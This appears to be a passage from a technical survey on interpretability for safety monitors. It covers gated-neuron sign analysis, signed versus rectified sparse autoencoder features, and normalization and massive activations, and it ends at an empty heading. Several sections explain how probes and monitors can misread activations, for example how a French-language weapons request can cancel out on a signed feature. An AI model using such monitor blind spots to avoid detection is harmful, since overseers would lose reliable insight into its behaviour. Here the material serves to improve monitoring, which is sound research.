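Sorting examples shows when a neuron is active. *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2025) adds a method that needs no text. It compares a neuron's write column with its two read rows using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. Two vectors count as aligned if their cosine is above 0.5 or below −0.5, which gives six classes of neurons.

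| Linear row and write column | Gate row aligned with write column | Gate row not aligned |
|---|---|---|
| Same direction | Enrichment | Conditional enrichment |
| Opposite directions | Depletion | Conditional depletion |
| Roughly perpendicular | Proportional change | Orthogonal output |

Reversing both the linear row and the write column leaves the neuron's effect unchanged, because the two minus signs cancel. So only the strength of the gate row's alignment with either one matters, not its sign.

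Suppose a neuron's linear row and write column both represent the word "review", and its gate row represents "a verb comes next". This is a conditional enrichment neuron: when the residual stream indicates that a verb comes next and already contains "review", the neuron adds more of it. A conditional depletion neuron would subtract some instead. If the gate value is slightly negative, SiLU's output is also negative, so the enrichment neuron subtracts "review" and the depletion neuron adds it.

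Conditional enrichment is common in the early and middle layers of all 12 models in the paper, while the last layers tend toward depletion. In Llama-3.2-3B, a quarter of all neurons write along a direction that they also read, and more than 80% of those are conditional enrichment neurons. The two read rows are usually close to perpendicular, but they can still represent one concept. For example, (1, 0) and (0, 1) are perpendicular, yet each has a cosine of 0.71 with (1, 1). Gerstner and Schütze call this double checking, because both values are positive in fewer contexts than either is alone.

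Oh, Ahn and Yu (2026), in *Reader-Writer Coupling in Transformer MLPs*, trained three plain GELU models with 405 million parameters each, in which 83% of neurons wrote against the direction that drove them. In those models, the weights alone were enough to tell whether a neuron wrote with or against that direction, because GELU's slope is positive on average for nearly every neuron. In a gated model, by contrast, a gate that is usually closed can reverse the effect inferred from the weights. A class name such as "enrichment" describes the neuron when its gate is open, which is the less common state for most neurons.

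### Neuron 31.9634

Neuron 9634 in the last layer of OLMo-7B (layer 31, counting from zero) shows how much a neuron's behaviour can differ from what one would expect from its weights. Its write column closely matches the output direction for the word "again", and both read rows point the opposite way, which makes it a depletion neuron. Gerstner and Schütze found that its gate value was positive and its linear value negative on 67.7% of tokens, even though one would expect the two values to have the same sign most of the time because the read rows are similar.

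In those cases, the neuron subtracts "again", and in the strongest examples the next word is usually an adverb such as "meanwhile", "instead" or "later". The outputs go as low as −5.12. When both values are positive, the output reaches 3.48, but the examples have no obvious pattern. One of the strongest is on "door" and another is on the end of "volcanoes". The examples with a negative gate and a positive linear value have no obvious pattern either.

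The clearest pattern appears when both values are negative, which happens on 17.34% of tokens. In the strongest examples, "again" is the next word or a plausible one, often right after "once". The output is positive, so the neuron makes "again" more likely. But the output never exceeds 1.58 in these cases, so a tool that saved only the highest outputs would have shown "door" and "volcanoes" but not "again".

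SiLU's dip below zero explains why the effect is small. When "again" is moderately present in the stream, both read rows give negative values, and two negative factors make a positive output. SiLU never goes below −0.28, so an output of 1.58 needs a linear value of about −5.7 or lower. With that linear value and a gate value of −5, the output is only 0.19. The neuron promotes "again" when "again" is a weak candidate, but has little effect when the gate value is far below zero.

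This example is a single neuron, which Gerstner and Schütze chose because they expected it to be interpretable. They inferred its function from its weights and examples, without switching it off to see what changed. In their 2025 paper, the same neuron has the opposite signs on its linear row and write column, so the "again" pattern appears with a negative gate value and a positive linear value. Both descriptions are correct, but a label like "both negative" is meaningful only for a particular set of weights.

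### Negative values that say nothing specific

Dam and Gopalakrishnan found that much of the combined effect of closed gates is generic, unlike the specific meaning of the "again" neuron's negative values. If a neuron's write column points along its linear row, a closed gate makes the neuron write slightly against what it reads. Added up over thousands of neurons, this makes each feed-forward layer partly cancel what the previous layer wrote.

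Setting the negative gate outputs to zero in one layer almost removed the cancellation between neighbouring layers. The average cosine between their outputs went from −0.18 to −0.03 in Qwen2.5-0.5B and from −0.22 to 0.03 in Llama-3.2-1B. But in the six models with the clearest cancellation, the next layer opposed random vectors with the same overall statistics about as strongly as it opposed the previous layer's real output (0.95 to 1.01 times). So the cancellation hardly depended on the previous layer's output for that particular token.

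They also trained small models from scratch with and without negative gate outputs, using the same starting weights and data. The models without negative outputs needed 8.7 billion tokens to reach the loss that the others reached after 5.7 billion. At that scale, negative outputs help a model learn faster but are not essential.

These results are compatible with those of Kong and colleagues, who found specific effects in about 1% of neurons. But a large drop in performance after zeroing many negative values does not show that each value represented something.

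### The sign that belongs with the write column

Researchers often label a neuron by comparing its write column with the model's output vocabulary and naming the neuron after the tokens the column promotes. Oskin (2026), in *Through the Looking Glass*, tested whether such names predict what a neuron does. Oskin amplified the components that carried a particular prediction, one at a time, and checked whether the scores of the named tokens moved as expected.

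| Model | Feed-forward layer | Components with negative output | Correct, sign ignored | Correct, sign ignored, negative output only | Correct, sign used |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Plain | 0% | 97% | n/a | 97% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Gated | 48% | 52% | 4% | 96% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Gated | 47% | 57% | 11% | 97% |

In the gated models, nearly half of these components had a negative output and therefore subtracted their write column. Amplifying one of these negative components usually made the named tokens less likely, so the names were right only 4 to 11% of the time. Multiplying the write column by the sign of the output fixed almost all of these errors. In a GELU model that Oskin trained himself, 4% of the components had a negative output, and names that ignored the sign were wrong for all of those.

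This difference follows from how the neurons compute their outputs, although GPT-2 also differs from the other two models in age, size and training data. A plain GELU neuron's negative outputs are always close to zero, whereas a gated neuron's linear value can make its output strongly negative. Many of Oskin's negative components may therefore have had open gates, unlike the closed gates in the "again" examples.

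In a second test, Oskin compared the effect on a component's own named tokens with the effect on tokens named for other components in the same predictions. With the sign included, the component's own tokens moved more in 97% of cases in GPT-2, 96% in Llama and 94% in Qwen.

A monitor that ignores the sign of a neuron's output could get the direction of its effect wrong. Suppose a neuron's write column points toward a direction that a probe uses to detect deception. On a token where the neuron's output is negative, it lowers the probe's score, but a dashboard that shows only the neuron's label and the size of its activation would suggest that it raises the score.

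### How to inspect a neuron

For a gated neuron, these findings suggest the following procedure:

1. **Record both factors.** Save the gate value and the linear value at every token, not just the output.
2. **Count the sign combinations.** If a neuron's gate is closed on 80% of tokens, a description based on open-gate examples leaves out most of its activity.
3. **Sort the examples within each combination.** Rank them by the size of the output and read each list separately, including the lists where the outputs are small.
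4. **Multiply the write column by the sign of the output.** The same neuron may promote a set of tokens in two combinations and suppress them in the other two.
5. **Test the description.** Zero the output for one sign combination only, and check whether the predicted behaviour changes more than it does after the same intervention on randomly chosen neurons.
6. **Keep the weights with the labels.** Some analysis software reverses the linear row and write column together, which also changes the names of the sign combinations.

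The top positive examples are not enough to interpret a plain GELU neuron, even though it has only one value to record. Neuron 5176 in Pythia distinguished words by how negative their pre-activations were, so it helps to sample examples from several ranges of negative values.

This takes more work than reading a list of top examples, and nobody can do it by hand for every neuron in a large model. It is most useful for the few neurons that contribute most to a probe's score or to the behaviour being studied. *GLUScope* does not directly support models that split the feed-forward layer into experts, so anyone studying those models would have to adapt it.

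### What remains untested for safety

None of these experiments tested for deception, harmful intent or any other concept that a safety monitor would normally target. Kong and colleagues tested grammar and general ability in models of up to 8 billion parameters, and Oskin's sign test covered next-token predictions in models of up to 1.5 billion. A neuron's effect on a word like "again" is easy to check because the word has a known direction in the output vocabulary, but a concept like "the model is misleading the user" has no single token to check against.

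Kong and colleagues compared zeroing Wasserstein neurons with a matched control on eight non-grammar benchmarks. TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, was the only one where zeroing these neurons gave the lower score in all three models. The gaps were 3 to 5 points, and each score had a margin of error of about 1.5 points. This could mean that negative values matter for truthfulness, or it could be noise in a multiple-choice test.

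*NeuroActiSep* (2026) uses feed-forward neurons to detect factual hallucinations, a task that matters more directly to safety. It compared three detector inputs built from a gated neuron: the output minus the gate value, the output minus the linear value, and the output minus the product of the gate and linear values. On Mistral, using either value alone worked much better than using their product. The differences on Qwen were modest, and on Llama the gate and linear versions were nearly tied. This comparison supports recording the gate and linear values separately, but it did not test whether their four sign combinations carry different information about hallucinations.

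A more direct experiment would take a working monitor, such as a probe for high-stakes requests, and zero the negative gate values in the layers before it. If this reduced the monitor's accuracy more than a control intervention that raised perplexity by the same amount, the monitor would depend on information that a list of top activations leaves out.

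## Choosing between signed and rectified features in a sparse autoencoder

The encoder's activation function determines whether a sparse autoencoder keeps negative values. Encoders usually use ReLU, JumpReLU or TopK, none of which outputs a negative number. The resulting features are rectified, so each one is either absent or present to some degree. Other encoders have signed features, which can represent one concept with positive values and another with negative values.

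### How the encoders follow from sparse coding

Sparse coding starts from a dictionary D, whose columns are feature directions, and looks for strengths z that rebuild an activation vector x from only a few of them. It minimizes

½‖x − (Dz + b)‖² + λR(z)

where b is a constant vector, R(z) penalizes active features and λ sets the weight of the penalty. Zhu, Khalili and Zhu (2025), in *AbsTopK*, derived the usual encoders from a single step of a standard algorithm for this problem, starting from z = 0:

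1. Move z down the gradient of the reconstruction error, with step size 1. This gives u = Dᵀ(x − b), which measures how far x − b points along each feature's direction.
2. Replace u with the z that minimizes ½‖z − u‖² + λR(z). This keeps z close to u while reducing the penalty.

The second operation is the activation function, and its form depends on R. Suppose R is the sum of the strengths when none are negative, and infinite otherwise. Each feature's strength z then minimizes ½(z − u)² + λz over z ≥ 0. The slope is zero at z = u − λ, so the minimizer is max(u − λ, 0), a shifted ReLU.

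If R instead counts the active features, keeping a positive u adds λ to the objective, and replacing it with 0 adds u²/2. The best choice is therefore to keep u unchanged once it reaches √(2λ) and set it to 0 below that, which is JumpReLU. If R has no penalty but allows at most k active features, the best choice is to keep the k largest positive values, which is TopK.

All three encoders produce only non-negative strengths, although the reconstruction error does not require this. AbsTopK is TopK without this restriction. It keeps the k values furthest from zero, with their signs. The table applies each function to u = (3, −2.5, 1.2, 0.4), with λ = 0.5 and k = 2.

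| Encoder | What limits the active features | Negative values | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | Price on total strength | Forbidden | (2.5, 0, 0.7, 0) |
| JumpReLU | Price per active feature | Forbidden | (3, 0, 1.2, 0) |
| TopK | At most k active | Forbidden | (3, 0, 1.2, 0) |
| AbsTopK | At most k active | Allowed | (3, −2.5, 0, 0) |

One step solves the problem only roughly. Trained autoencoders therefore replace Dᵀ with a separate learned matrix and −Dᵀb with a learned constant.

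### One axis with two ends

Suppose a model represents gender along one direction d of length 1, so that x = b + c·d. The coefficient c is +2 for "man", −2 for "woman" and 0 for most other words.

A signed dictionary needs only the feature d. The encoder computes d · (x − b), which equals c, and the decoder rebuilds x exactly in all three cases.

A rectified dictionary with only d gives strengths of 2, 0 and 0. "Woman" and a word with no gender both get 0, and the squared error on "woman" is 4. Adding a second feature with direction −d corrects this, because "woman" activates it with a strength of 2 and the reconstruction is 2 × (−d) = −2d. The dictionary now has one more entry than the signed one, but the representation is just as sparse because no word activates both features.

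A single rectified feature could also represent the whole axis if the autoencoder learned b − 2d as its constant. Its strength would then be 4 for "man", 2 for neutral words and 0 for "woman". But the feature would be active on almost every word, which the sparsity penalty discourages.

Trained dictionaries contain opposed pairs of features. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo et al., 2025) examined Gemma Scope, a public set of JumpReLU autoencoders, on Gemma 2 2B and found that most features active on over 30% of tokens had a partner pointing almost exactly the other way. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) supports this with a theoretical result that the best non-negative autoencoder uses one feature for a variable that is usually zero and an opposed pair for one that usually isn't. These pairs disappear under AbsTopK.

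### What AbsTopK improved

Zhu and colleagues trained AbsTopK, TopK and JumpReLU autoencoders on two layers each of GPT-2 Small, Pythia-70M, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen3-4B. Every dictionary had 16 times as many features as the residual stream has dimensions. AbsTopK had the lowest reconstruction error in most of these settings.

They also ran six tests from SAEBench, a benchmark suite for sparse autoencoders. The table shows scores averaged over the eight combinations of model and layer. Higher scores are better on all six tests.

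| Test | What it measures | AbsTopK | TopK | JumpReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious correlation removal | Removing gender cues from a profession classifier | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.21 |
| Targeted probe perturbation | Disabling one probe without harming others | 0.32 | 0.26 | 0.28 |
| RAVEL | Changing one fact about an entity and no others | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Sparse probing | Detecting a property from a few features | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.67 |
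| Unlearning | Removing hazardous biology knowledge only | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| Absorption | Keeping related concepts in separate features | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.67 |

AbsTopK led in all eight settings on the first two tests, which intervene on features. On sparse probing, the test closest to what a monitor does, its average gain was only 0.01 to 0.02, and it came last of the three methods in one Pythia layer and one Qwen layer.

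The probing test averages each feature over all the tokens in a text. This could put signed features at a disadvantage, because values of +2 on one token and −2 on another average to 0, while two rectified features would keep the values separate.

Another experiment steered Qwen and Gemma toward safer behaviour. It compared the autoencoders with difference-in-means, a common averaging method for computing steering vectors from labelled examples, which earlier studies had found better for steering than sparse autoencoders. The experiment measured safety with HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, and damage to other abilities with MMLU, a test of general knowledge.

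| Model and layer | Measure | Unsteered | Best rectified | AbsTopK | Difference-in-means |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, 18 | HarmBench | 17.0 | 79.1 | 81.3 | 80.6 |
| | MMLU | 77.3 | 75.2 | 75.9 | 75.8 |
| Qwen3-4B, 20 | HarmBench | 17.0 | 78.5 | 79.0 | 80.0 |
| | MMLU | 77.3 | 75.7 | 76.4 | 76.4 |
| Gemma 2 2B, 12 | HarmBench | 19.0 | 69.8 | 70.2 | 70.8 |
| | MMLU | 52.2 | 49.1 | 51.3 | 51.0 |
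| Gemma 2 2B, 16 | HarmBench | 19.0 | 70.2 | 71.7 | 72.0 |
| | MMLU | 52.2 | 48.5 | 51.0 | 50.8 |

AbsTopK beat difference-in-means on HarmBench in one of the four settings and lost by up to a point in the others. Its clearest advantage over rectified features was on Gemma, where it preserved 2 to 2.5 more points of MMLU. Zhu and colleagues give no error bars for these scores, so the smallest differences may be noise.

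The dictionaries were also the same size, but one signed feature can replace two rectified ones. Some of the gain may therefore come from extra capacity, which a larger rectified dictionary could also provide.

### Worse reconstruction but better stability

Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) got different results on real activations in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*. They studied identifiability, meaning whether two training runs on the same data produce the same features. They matched the features of separately trained autoencoders and measured how similar their directions were and how much the sets of active features overlapped.

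| Data | Encoder | Reconstruction error | Similarity of directions | Overlap of active features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, random directions | TopK | 0.447 | 0.606 | 0.113 |
| | AbsTopK | 0.318 | 0.935 | 0.487 |
| Synthetic, clustered directions | TopK | 0.357 | 0.633 | 0.149 |
| | AbsTopK | 0.303 | 0.804 | 0.393 |
| Pythia-160M | TopK | 0.166 | 0.813 | 0.398 |
| | AbsTopK | 0.177 | 0.873 | 0.631 |
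| DINOv2 (a vision model) | TopK | 0.217 | 0.836 | 0.519 |
| | AbsTopK | 0.235 | 0.862 | 0.524 |

On synthetic data, AbsTopK cut the error by 29% and 15%. But the researchers generated those data from 4,096 directions with coefficients equally likely to be positive or negative. A rectified dictionary needs 8,192 features to represent both signs of every direction, and every autoencoder in the experiment had 4,096. On real activations, AbsTopK's error was 7 to 8% higher than TopK's, possibly because few real features use both signs equally. However, Nelson and colleagues suggest that differences in training may explain the conflict with Zhu and colleagues' results.

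The SAEBench results conflict too. On Pythia-160M, TopK scored higher than AbsTopK on spurious correlation removal (0.381 vs. 0.330), targeted probe perturbation (0.043 vs. 0.031) and sparse probing (0.909 vs. 0.906). Nelson and colleagues note that the spurious correlation test zeroes features, which may favour TopK because a zero in TopK clearly means "absent".

AbsTopK's better stability could still matter to someone running a monitor. If retraining an autoencoder changes which features are active on the same text, every label and alarm threshold has to be rechecked. On Pythia, AbsTopK raised the overlap in active features from 40% to 63%.

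Nelson and colleagues also tried running the encoder for five steps instead of one and penalizing overlap between features that are active together. The reconstruction error fell to 0.148, the lowest for Pythia, but the overlap between features from different runs was only 0.375, so good reconstruction does not guarantee stable features.

### A signed encoder with a learned threshold

AbsTopK activates the same number of features on every token. Wieciech, Awrahman and colleagues (2026), in *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, designed a signed encoder in which that number can vary. It computes t = d · (x − b) for each feature direction d and then makes two separate decisions:

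1. A gate computes αt + β, with learned α and β. If the result is above a learned threshold, the feature is positive. If it is below minus that threshold, the feature is negative. Otherwise the output is 0.
2. For an active feature, a separate calculation sets the strength by multiplying t by a learned factor and adding an offset.

The sparsity penalty applies only to the gate, so it does not reduce every active value by λ, as a penalty on total strength does in a ReLU encoder. A second reconstruction loss trains the gate directly. Without that loss, 98% of features were dead, meaning they never activated.

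On synthetic data with 128 signed axes, 128 signed features reconstructed the data as well as 256 rectified ones, as expected from the gender example. Both had a reconstruction error of 0.00996, compared with 0.01298 for 128 rectified features.

Wieciech and colleagues used real activations from Pythia-1B and SmolLM3-3B. They compared 16,384 signed features with 16,384 and 32,768 rectified features in otherwise similar gated autoencoders, with about 64 features active per token. R² is the share of variation in the activations that the autoencoder reproduces.

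| Model | Activations | R² against equal size | R² against double size | Share of dead features against double size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B | Feed-forward output | +0.017 | +0.016 | −74 points |
| | Attention output | −0.008 | −0.008 | −35 points |
| | Residual stream | +0.0001 | +0.0005 | −54 points |
| SmolLM3-3B | Feed-forward output | +0.013 | +0.022 | −82 points |
| | Attention output | −0.006 | −0.007 | −62 points |
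| | Residual stream | −0.002 | −0.001 | −41 points |

Signed features reconstructed feed-forward outputs better and attention outputs slightly worse. On the residual stream, which many monitors read, there was almost no difference.

The signed dictionary matched a rectified one twice its size, but the size difference overstates its advantage because much of the larger dictionary was unused. On Pythia's feed-forward output, 74% of the 32,768 rectified features were dead, leaving about 8,600.

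The training method also mattered at least as much as the sign. On that same output, with 32,768 features each, the new signed design reached an R² of 0.741, the rectified gated design 0.711 and AbsTopK 0.666. AbsTopK kept its own type of encoder, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of the selection rule.

The larger signed version was unstable on SmolLM3's residual stream, where R² fell as low as −4.3. Wieciech and colleagues traced the instability to the start of threshold learning. They recommend starting with small thresholds and resetting the thresholds of dead features.

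### Why rectified features can be the better choice

Many concepts that matter for monitoring have no natural opposite. For example, a request either mentions a nerve agent or doesn't, so a feature for this concept needs only zero and positive values. A signed encoder can still use the negative side of such a feature for something else, and the evidence suggests that it usually does.

Wieciech and colleagues had two language models examine 150 signed features without being told what each one was. The models described the texts that activated each side of a feature, then classified the relation between the sides. Of the 135 features they agreed on, only 2 had sides with opposite meanings. One of those contrasted concrete, countable nouns with abstract plural ones.

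The judges found the two sides unrelated in 64% of cases, compared with 65% for randomly paired features and 59% for AbsTopK. Agreement between the judges was moderate. Even when both sets of texts came from the same side of a feature, the judges found them related only 75% of the time, so 64% may be an overestimate. But the same judges rated the random pairs and found them unrelated about as often as the two sides of the signed features.

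Opposed pairs of rectified features did no better, and 63% of them were unrelated. Sun and colleagues found something similar in one pair at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. Its two features seemed to track casino facts and the search for a buyer in one text, and healthcare and a press conference in another. The pair seemed to mark which topic was active, without either feature having a fixed meaning.

Joining unrelated concepts in one feature can hide one of them. Wieciech and colleagues considered two equally common concepts that never occur together and whose directions have cosine c, where c is zero or negative. They calculated that the best shared direction loses (1 + c)/2 of the concepts' squared length. This loss is zero for exact opposites and rises to half for perpendicular concepts, though a small dictionary may still join perpendicular concepts.

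Suppose weapons requests have direction (1, 0), French text has direction (0, 1), and one signed feature with direction (0.71, −0.71) covers both. A weapons request in English gives 0.71, and harmless French text gives −0.71. A weapons request in French gives 0, the same as a text with neither property, so a monitor that relies on this feature misses it. Two rectified features, one along each original direction, would detect both properties.

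Signed features worked well as two-way controls. Wieciech and colleagues set each feature to strongly positive and strongly negative values and compared the changes in next-token log-probabilities. Their score is 1 when the two changes are exact opposites. Signed features averaged 0.83, while random directions scored between −0.35 and −0.49 and opposed rectified pairs between −0.38 and −0.71. So a feature can move the model's predictions in opposite directions even when the names for its two ends are not opposites.

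An operator can still steer both ways with a rectified encoder. Rectification restricts only the encoder's outputs, so the operator can subtract a feature's direction from the activations as well as add it.

### How to decide for a given monitor

It helps to check first whether the target has two opposite ends. A developer can collect examples of each end and of neutral text, average the activations for each group, and subtract the neutral average from the other two. If the resulting vectors have a cosine near −1, the ends lie on one line and a signed feature suits them. A cosine near 0 suggests two separate concepts. To check an existing signed feature, someone who doesn't know its label can read the strongest examples of each sign and judge whether they are opposites. That person should also judge some randomly paired features, mixed in with the real ones, because people can find a contrast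 between almost any two lists.

The next step is to count opposed pairs in a rectified dictionary. Sun and colleagues compare each feature with every other feature, multiplying the cosine between their encoder weights by the cosine between their decoder directions. The feature's score is the highest of these products. Cosines of −0.97 and −0.96 give a product of 0.93. Two near-duplicates also score high, so the count should include only pairs in which both cosines are negative.

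Each member should also be confirmed as active on real text before it is counted. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) reports a test on artificial data in which one dictionary feature lined up almost perfectly with both ends of an opposed pair but activated for only one. A count based on direction alone would have recorded both as found.

Wieciech and colleagues estimate that, for activations of length 2,048, signed features reduce the number of parameters in a dictionary once about 0.3% of the underlying features form pairs of exact opposites. This reduction is not evidence of whether the monitor will be more accurate.

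To compare the accuracy of signed and rectified features, the developer should train both autoencoders on the same activations with the same number of active features. The developer should also train a rectified autoencoder with a dictionary twice the size, to separate the effect of signs from that of capacity. The developer can choose features and alarm thresholds on one set of examples, then measure on another how many targets each monitor detects at the same false-alarm rate. The comparison should include a linear probe, and difference-in-means if the features will also be used for steering. Steering tests should measure both the intended change and any loss of general ability. Repeating the training with several random seeds shows whether the chosen features reappear.

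A monitor that uses signed features should split each value z into max(z, 0) and max(−z, 0) before averaging over tokens or fitting a probe. The positive and negative ends then get separate weights and labels, so an unrelated concept at the negative end can't lower the alarm score. Splitting z can't recover concepts that have already cancelled each other out, as in the French example.

Rectified features are the safer default for a property that is either present or absent. Public dictionaries such as Gemma Scope already provide them, and signed features changed sparse-probing scores by at most about 0.02 on average. Training a signed dictionary makes more sense when the target property runs between two opposites, when memory is limited, or when the monitor reads feed-forward outputs.

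## Reading activations on either side of a normalization layer

A developer can attach a probe to the residual stream before a normalization layer or to the normalized vector after it. The main difference is the vector's Euclidean length (the square root of the sum of its squared entries), which varies from token to token before the layer but hardly at all after it.

### What LayerNorm and RMSNorm remove

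The two functions are:

RMSNorm(x) = γ ⊙ x / r

LayerNorm(x) = γ ⊙ (x − μ) / σ + β

Here r is the root mean square of the entries of x, μ is their mean, and σ is their standard deviation. The model learns the gains γ and the shifts β, which are the same for every token. (A tiny constant in the denominator prevents division by zero.) In the table, every gain is 1 and every shift is 0.

| Input | RMSNorm | LayerNorm |
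|---|---|---|
| (4, 2, 0, 2) | (1.63, 0.82, 0, 0.82) | (1.41, 0, −1.41, 0) |
| Doubled: (8, 4, 0, 4) | (1.63, 0.82, 0, 0.82) | (1.41, 0, −1.41, 0) |
| 10 added: (14, 12, 10, 12) | (1.16, 0.99, 0.83, 0.99) | (1.41, 0, −1.41, 0) |

Doubling the input changes neither output, because both functions remove the input's length. Before the gains are applied, every output has length √d, which is 2 here. LayerNorm also removes the mean, so adding 10 to every entry changes only the RMSNorm output. *Geometric Interpretation of Layer Normalization and a Comparative Analysis with RMSNorm* (Gupta, Ozdemir and Anumanchipalli, 2024) describes subtracting the mean as removing the part of x that points along (1, 1, …, 1). The gains and shifts are the same for every token, so they can't restore the removed lengths and means, which differ from token to token.

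Losing the mean makes little difference in practice. Gupta and colleagues ran a million Wikipedia tokens through seven models and found that the hidden vectors had, on average, almost no component along (1, 1, …, 1). This was true even of Llama 2 and Llama 3, whose RMSNorm does not remove that component. *Enjoy Your Layer Normalization with the Computational Efficiency of RMSNorm* (2026) shows that in most common architectures, the preceding linear layers can subtract the mean instead, which turns LayerNorm into RMSNorm.

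### When a probe and the next layer disagree

Suppose a probe on the raw residual stream flags a vector as dangerous when its first entry exceeds 2, so it flags (3, 6) but not (1, 2). RMSNorm turns both vectors into (0.63, 1.26), so the feed-forward layer that follows produces the same output for both, and no probe on the normalized vectors can distinguish them.

Later layers may still respond to the difference, because the block adds the layer's output to the original stream. If that output is (2, 0), the two streams become (3, 2) and (5, 6), which point in different directions.

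For the properties that researchers have tested, probes work about equally well before and after normalization. *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance* (2026) compared the two using probes that recover grammatical links between words. Such a probe can absorb LayerNorm's gains, shifts and mean subtraction into its own weights, so only the division by each token's σ can affect the result. The best score was 0.7755 on the raw activations and 0.7741 on the normalized ones. The gap exceeded 0.015 only in the deepest layers, where the raw activations became much longer vectors.

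*A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (Aparin and Gaintseva, 2026) tested probes for truthfulness, sentiment and toxicity in seven models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. Probes trained on activation vectors rescaled to length 1 were nearly as accurate as those trained on the raw vectors, while probes given only the length performed close to chance.

Length can still shift a raw probe's score. If one vector is 50% longer than another in the same direction, w · h is 50% further from zero while the constant b stays the same. The table shows the standard deviation of length divided by its mean, three-quarters of the way through four of the models.

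| Model | Last prompt token | All prompt tokens | Generated tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 8% | 140% | 13% |
| Llama-3.1-8B (base) | 9% | 126% | 90% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 7% | 479% | 11% |
| Gemma-2-9B-it | 53% | 100% | 21% |

In Llama and Qwen, the middle column is high largely because the first token's vector is far longer than the rest. Gemma's vector lengths vary widely even at the last prompt token, from 17% on biomedical questions to 88% on scientific papers. Aparin and Gaintseva suspect that the extra normalization after each of Gemma's layers causes this. With so much variation, an alarm threshold set on one kind of text could work poorly on another, even if the probe's direction is right.

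### One very large coordinate

RMSNorm barely changes a vector of 4,096 entries whose absolute values are all near 1, because the vector's root mean square is about 1. If one entry becomes 1,000, the mean square rises to (4,095 + 1,000,000) / 4,096 ≈ 245, and the root mean square to 15.7. RMSNorm then shrinks every entry about sixteenfold, the ordinary ones from 1 to 0.064 and the large one from 1,000 to 63.9.

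Before the layer applies its gains, no normalized entry can exceed √4,096 = 64. Raising the large entry from 1,000 to 10,000 would therefore hardly change its normalized value, but it would shrink the other normalized values by another factor of ten.

A large entry causes different problems on the two sides of the normalization layer. Suppose a probe's score of 2 comes entirely from ordinary entries. On the normalized side, the score falls to 0.13 when the large entry appears, so a probe with a threshold of 1 misses the example. On the raw side, the ordinary entries keep their values, but a stray weight of 0.01 on the large coordinate adds 10 to the score. The division that shrinks the normalized score also weakens a steering vector added to the ordinary entries.

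Researchers call such values massive activations. Mingjie Sun and others (2024) defined them as activations with an absolute value above 100 and at least 1,000 times the layer's median. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos, 2026) notes that these thresholds are too high for small models, which show the same pattern at lower values.

Massive activations occur mostly on the first token and on delimiters such as full stops. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) tested each vocabulary item in the first position in seven Llama and Qwen models. At least 98% of the items developed massive activations there, but they rarely did in later positions. In Llama 2 7B, the feed-forward layer in the second block adds the large values, and the one in the thirty-first block cancels them by adding values of the opposite sign.

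In the blocks between, normalization gives all the affected tokens almost the same vector. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that the first token's vector in Qwen3-4B also stayed nearly constant across prompts from different tasks. A probe can read very little from such a token, and including it in an average over tokens mostly adds a large constant.

### What produces massive activations

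Gated feed-forward layers can produce very large values because each neuron multiplies a gate value by a linear value. If both grow with the same input entry, their product grows with the square of that entry. Sun, Canziani and colleagues traced the massive activations in Llama 2 7B to neurons whose two read rows, one for the gate value and one for the linear value, are nearly parallel. Their explanation assumes that SiLU barely changes the affected tokens' gate values.

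*Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* tested that assumption in six models and found that it approximately held in only one. The paper instead traces the effect to a single entry of the normalized input. In one Llama-3.2-1B example, entry 894 was 8.8 on the first token and at most about 1 in magnitude on the other four. When this entry is large and positive, neuron 1417 dominates the layer's output, and its write column has the shape of the massive activation. When the researchers gave the layer random inputs, moving the largest value to entry 894 produced massive activations, but moving it to entry 0 or 1742 did not.

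Neither mechanism shows that gating is necessary. Sun, Canziani and colleagues tested whether it is by training 7-billion-parameter models from scratch on 100 billion tokens, changing one part of the design at a time.

| Change to the baseline | Perplexity | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|
| None (SwiGLU, RMSNorm before each layer) | 10.1 | 3,818 |
| Plain GELU feed-forward layer | 10.1 | 3,369 |
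| Linear feed-forward layer | 12.5 | 688 |
| Attention layers only | 10.8 | 637 |
| RMSNorm also after each layer | 9.8 | 520 |
| RMSNorm after each layer, and before it only for queries and keys | 10.0 | 92 |
| Dynamic Tanh instead of RMSNorm | 10.0 | 153 |

The plain GELU model had massive activations nearly as large as the SwiGLU model's, so switching to an ungated layer is unlikely to help a monitor avoid them. Changing the normalization reduced the largest value by a factor of 7 to 41 without raising perplexity. The usual design lets large values build up because it normalizes only each layer's input, not the output added to the residual stream.

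Activation size also depends on the training method. Turning off weight decay, which pulls weights toward zero during training, raised the largest activation in the baseline model to 12,275. McClendon and colleagues confirmed the role of weight decay by continuing a training run with and without it. The typical activation size kept rising without weight decay and fell with it.

McClendon and colleagues also explain why large activation values can be useful in training. Normalization removes most of their size before they reach the next layer, but it divides the training gradient at each token by the root mean square of that token's activations. A large value therefore shrinks the gradients at a token that would otherwise receive very large ones from the many later tokens that attend to it.

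Which coordinates carry massive activations depends partly on chance. Three training runs of Pythia-410M differing only in random seed shared none of their top three coordinates. Within one run, the top three stopped changing after about 4,000 of 143,000 steps. A list of outlier coordinates may therefore remain valid for later checkpoints of a model, but not for a retrained one.

### Neurons that change confidence through the final scale

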